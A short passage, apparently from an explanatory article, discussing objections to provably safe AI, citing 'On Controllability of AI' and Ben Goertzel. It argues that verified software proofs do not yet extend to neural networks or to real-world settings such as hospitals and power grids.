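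Critics doubted the idea before either proposal appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that a revision to physics could make a proof about real-world AI irrelevant, and that any design that could be proved safe would probably need more computation than is feasible. The paper also suggests that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible.

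That last objection is now weak for ordinary software, because the proofs for 123 open-source libraries cover real programs in compiled form. But code runs on processors whose instructions are exactly defined, and nothing comparable exists for neural networks or the outside world. The proofs did need a small world model, of a RISC-V processor and parts of Linux, but engineers can test that model against the real systems. Both proposals would need a trustworthy model of a hospital or a power grid before a proof could show that an AI is safe to use there, and none of the benchmarks tests whether anyone could build one.
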